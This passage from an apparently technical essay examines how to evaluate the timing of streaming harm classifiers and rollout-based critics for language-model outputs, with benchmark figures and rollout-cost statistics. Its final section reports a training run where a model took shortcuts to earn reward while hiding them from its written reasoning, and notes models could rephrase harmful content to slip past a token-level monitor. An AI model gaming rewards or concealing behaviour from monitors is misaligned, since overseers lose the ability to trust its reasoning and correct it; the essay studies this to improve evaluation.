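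This also makes it hard to tell what Yu and colleagues' training changed. Adding partial responses to the training data raised first-sentence detection on WildGuardTest from 53.9% to 83.5%, and detection improved at later sentences too. Yu and colleagues argue that the later gains show more than a shift in the threshold, but a lower threshold would raise detection at every sentence. Comparing false alarms after training with and without the partial responses would be a better check.

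QwenGuardTest comes closer to measuring timing because each alarm can be compared with a marked sentence where the harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful responses from QwenGuardTest. They counted an alarm as on time if it came at any point up to the end of the marked sentence, since such sentences often start with neutral words. The table gives their results for classifiers with 8 billion parameters, including versions of StreamGuard trained on the most or least harmful of 16 rollouts instead of the average. The last column covers harmless responses that contain alarming words.

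| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average rollout | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, most harmful rollout | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, least harmful rollout | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard does better than Qwen3Guard-Stream because it misses fewer responses. Their timing was practically the same. Of the responses each one flagged, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 97.6% on time.

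QwenGuardTest also provides little evidence about harm that begins later in a response. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, which leaves only about 73 with a later onset. Even in those, an alarm at the first token counts as on time, so the test can detect alarms that come too late but not ones that come too early. A classifier that flagged everything immediately would score 100%. The version trained on the most harmful rollout fits this pattern, with both the most on-time alarms and the most false ones.

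Anthropic's truncation test has the same limitation, but it measures whether the text users see before the response stops is harmful, which matters more directly to them. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks against a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers. When the output classifier stopped a response, they cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question. It rated 117 of these partial responses harmful, which is 1.17% of all attempts.

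The rate among responses that the output classifier stopped must be higher, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier had already blocked. If the output classifier stopped 5,000 responses, 117 would be 2.3% of them, and if it stopped 1,000, 11.7%. But the system never blocked 330 attempts, so late stops were probably not its main weakness. The test takes little work to repeat because it needs no marked onsets. It must be paired with a measure of false alarms, since a classifier that always stopped at the first token would get a perfect result.

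### Alarms compared with human-marked onsets

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, looked for early alarms directly. They selected 300 responses in which the harmful passages were easy to locate. People marked the explicitly harmful tokens, and the first marked token counted as the onset. The researchers then recorded where each of three classifiers first raised an alarm, as a fraction of the response's length.

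Two of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor from Li and colleagues, were trained on token-level labels. Their alarms came near the start of the response much more often than the onsets did. Alarms from the third, Fang and colleagues' own NExT-Guard, closely followed the distribution of onsets. NExT-Guard uses no token-level labels. It takes a classifier built to judge complete responses, separates its internal activity into many features, and tracks those more active in harmful examples.

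Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to overfitting, with the two classifiers reacting to single words instead of the context. Different definitions of harm could explain part of the gap. Qwen3Guard's labels start from a forecast, which can turn unsafe before explicit harm appears. Li and colleagues' sentence-labelling instructions count even announcing steps for hurting a public figure as harmful. A classifier that learned either definition perfectly would still seem early to people who mark only explicit harm.

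The comparison is also weak because two distributions can match even when the individual alarms are mistimed. Suppose the harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 60% of the way through another. A classifier that raised its alarms at 60% and 20% respectively would match the distribution of onsets exactly, despite being 40 percentage points late on the first response and 40 points early on the second. Measuring the distance between alarm and onset in each response would reveal such errors, but Fang and colleagues plot only the distributions. They also chose responses in which the harm is easy to locate, which leaves out those that become harmful gradually, where timing is hardest to judge.

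Li and colleagues treat early stopping as a strength. Their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%. Whether this is early depends on where the harm began. The harmful responses in their dataset average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first one would appear around the second sentence on average. A stop after 18% of the text, around the fourth sentence, could then be slightly late.

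### Marking the onset

Li and colleagues tried three ways of labelling harmful words automatically. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on each set of labels and measured how well it classified responses. The F1 scores below, out of 100, are averages for harmful and harmless responses.

| Method | Words labelled harmful | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Words to which a safety-trained model and its uncensored version give very different probabilities | 89.9 |
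| Deleting words | Words that GPT-4o-mini removes to make the response harmless | 92.8 |
| Word classes | Nouns, verbs and other content words in sentences that a language model judges harmful | 97.9 |

The researchers also read examples and found the first two methods unreliable. Because of shallow alignment, comparing models could label a harmless "Sure" as harmful and miss the instructions that follow, which may explain why this method did worst. The resulting monitor caught 99% of harmful responses, but 18% of its alarms were false.

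The third method performed best by a wide margin, but the comparison tested verdicts on whole responses, not timing. A monitor can classify a response correctly by flagging enough words anywhere in it. The third method's labels also don't mark precisely where the harm begins, because they count every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful, even if the sentence starts innocently.

For a test set of a few hundred responses, people can mark onsets more carefully. Two readers could each mark the earliest and latest tokens at which the harmful content could reasonably begin. An alarm between the two marks is on time, and any other alarm gets a distance in tokens, negative if early and positive if late. Reporting the spread of these distances, with missed responses counted separately, would show errors that an average could hide.

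### Checking a critic against rollouts

Rollouts are a better reference than a marked onset for judging the timing of a forecaster or a training critic, because the outcome may have changed long before or after the onset. The following procedure tests a score's timing against both references on the same responses.

1. Mark the range of possible onsets in each response, and any point where the response changes direction.
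2. Choose prefixes just before and after these points, and some where nothing important seems to happen.
3. Sample rollouts from each prefix with the model that will write the real responses, at its usual temperature, and score the finished responses.
4. Compare the critic's estimates with the rollout averages separately for each part of the response and around each change of direction.

The last step matters because most tokens hardly affect the outcome. A critic could have a small average error over a whole response and still miss the one sentence that decides the outcome. The mathematics critics that barely beat chance at predicting the direction of change show that this risk is real.

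The choice of test texts matters as much as the number of rollouts, because a score based on the prompt alone will do well if every harmful response is harmful from the first word. The table lists four kinds of text that would distinguish such a score from one that follows the response, and shows how the scores should behave. Both columns describe a harm score, so a critic's estimate of the chance of an acceptable response should move in the opposite direction.

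| Text | Detector | Forecaster or training critic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless throughout, with alarming words such as "overdose" | Stays low | Stays low |
| Begins to comply, then refuses before giving any reviews | Stays low | Rises with the opening, falls at the refusal |
| Begins to refuse, then supplies the reviews | Rises at the first review | Starts low, rises when the refusal gives way |
| Harmless for several paragraphs, then harmful | Rises at the harmful passage | Rises once most continuations turn harmful |

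The second and third kinds test late turns in both directions. They work best in pairs that share the same text up to the turn. The score depends only on the prefix, so it must be identical up to that point, and any difference afterwards comes from the turn.

### What the rollouts cost

The standard error of a value estimated from K rollouts is

√( v(1 − v) / K ),

where v is the true value and each rollout scores 0 or 1. This gives the earlier figure of 0.125 for 16 rollouts at a value of 0.5. Measuring a change requires estimates at two prefixes, and their errors combine. For a change from v₁ to v₂ to equal two standard errors, each prefix needs about

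K = 4 × [ v₁(1 − v₁) + v₂(1 − v₂) ] / (v₁ − v₂)²

rollouts.

| Change in value | Size | Rollouts per prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.28, when the model begins to comply | 0.42 | 10 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.10 | about 200 |
| 0.525 to 0.475 | 0.05 | about 800 |

Large changes therefore take few rollouts to confirm, but a small one can take more than a thousand. If the true change is 0.05, the measured change will exceed two standard errors only about half the time with 800 rollouts per prefix. Detecting that change 80% of the time takes about 1,600. If each continuation averages 200 tokens, testing ten prefixes in each of 100 responses takes 160 million tokens with 800 rollouts per prefix, and 3.2 million with 16.

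Researchers who want to know how a critic handles a type of turn can use fewer rollouts per response by spreading them over many responses. With 16 rollouts before the turn and 16 after it in each of 100 responses, or 3,200 in total, the average change has a standard error from sampling of about 0.018, so an average change of 0.05 would be detectable. The estimate for any single response would still be imprecise.

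Researchers can find one large change in a single response by estimating the value at widely spaced prefixes, then searching between the two neighboring prefixes whose values differ most. In a 400-token response, ten evenly spaced prefixes leave gaps of 40 tokens, and halving one gap six times narrows the change to a single token. With 16 rollouts at each of the first ten prefixes and 50 at each of the next six, the search takes 460 rollouts. It can fail if the value rises and falls several times within the gap. Researchers should measure the size of the change again with new rollouts, because choosing the largest of several noisy differences tends to exaggerate it.

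Noise in the rollouts also makes a critic look worse than it is. At a value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would have a mean squared error of 0.0156 against averages of 16 rollouts. If the measured error is 0.040, the critic accounts for only about 0.024 of it. Subtracting v̂(1 − v̂)/(K − 1) from the squared error at each prefix, where v̂ is the average of K rollouts, corrects for this noise on average.

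More rollouts can't correct mistakes by the model that scores them. Suppose this judge misses 10% of harmful endings and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A true harm rate of h then appears as

0.9h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.85h.

Every change is measured at 85% of its true size, so a change of 0.05 appears as 0.0425 and takes nearly 40% more rollouts to detect. If the critic learned from the same judge, it will share many of the judge's mistakes, and the two will agree more than they should. People should therefore check a sample of the finished rollouts, especially those with late refusals, where it may be unclear how a judge should label a partly harmful response.

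### Training on the score

Developers can also use a token-level score to train the model that writes the responses, which makes timing more important. Li and colleagues tried this with a version of DPO that lowers the probability of each token in a rejected response in proportion to the monitor's harm score, rather than treating all tokens equally. A score that rises too early would therefore suppress neutral openings, and one that rises too late would barely suppress the decisive words.

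GPT-4.1 rated the resulting models' harmlessness from 1 to 10 in eight categories. The average was 4.2 with token-level weights and 3.5 with standard DPO. Most of the difference came from emotional harm, where the rating was 7.2 with token-level weights and 2.6 with standard DPO. For physical harm, token-level weights did worse than standard DPO, with a rating of 3.9 compared with 5.7, and 3.9 was also the rating before any training. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they didn't test whether the monitor's timing affected the result.

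Training on a score can also break the link between the score and the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task. The penalty reached the model's written reasoning by accident.

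*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 0.364 = 0.459, compared with 0.112 at the start). In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

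A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A token-level harm score could fail in the same way. If training penalises the words at which the score rises, the model may learn to phrase the same harmful content so that the score rises later or not at all. A timing test on responses from before training can't detect this, so developers need to repeat the test on the trained model's own responses, with new labels for where the harmful content begins and a judge that wasn't used to produce the reward.
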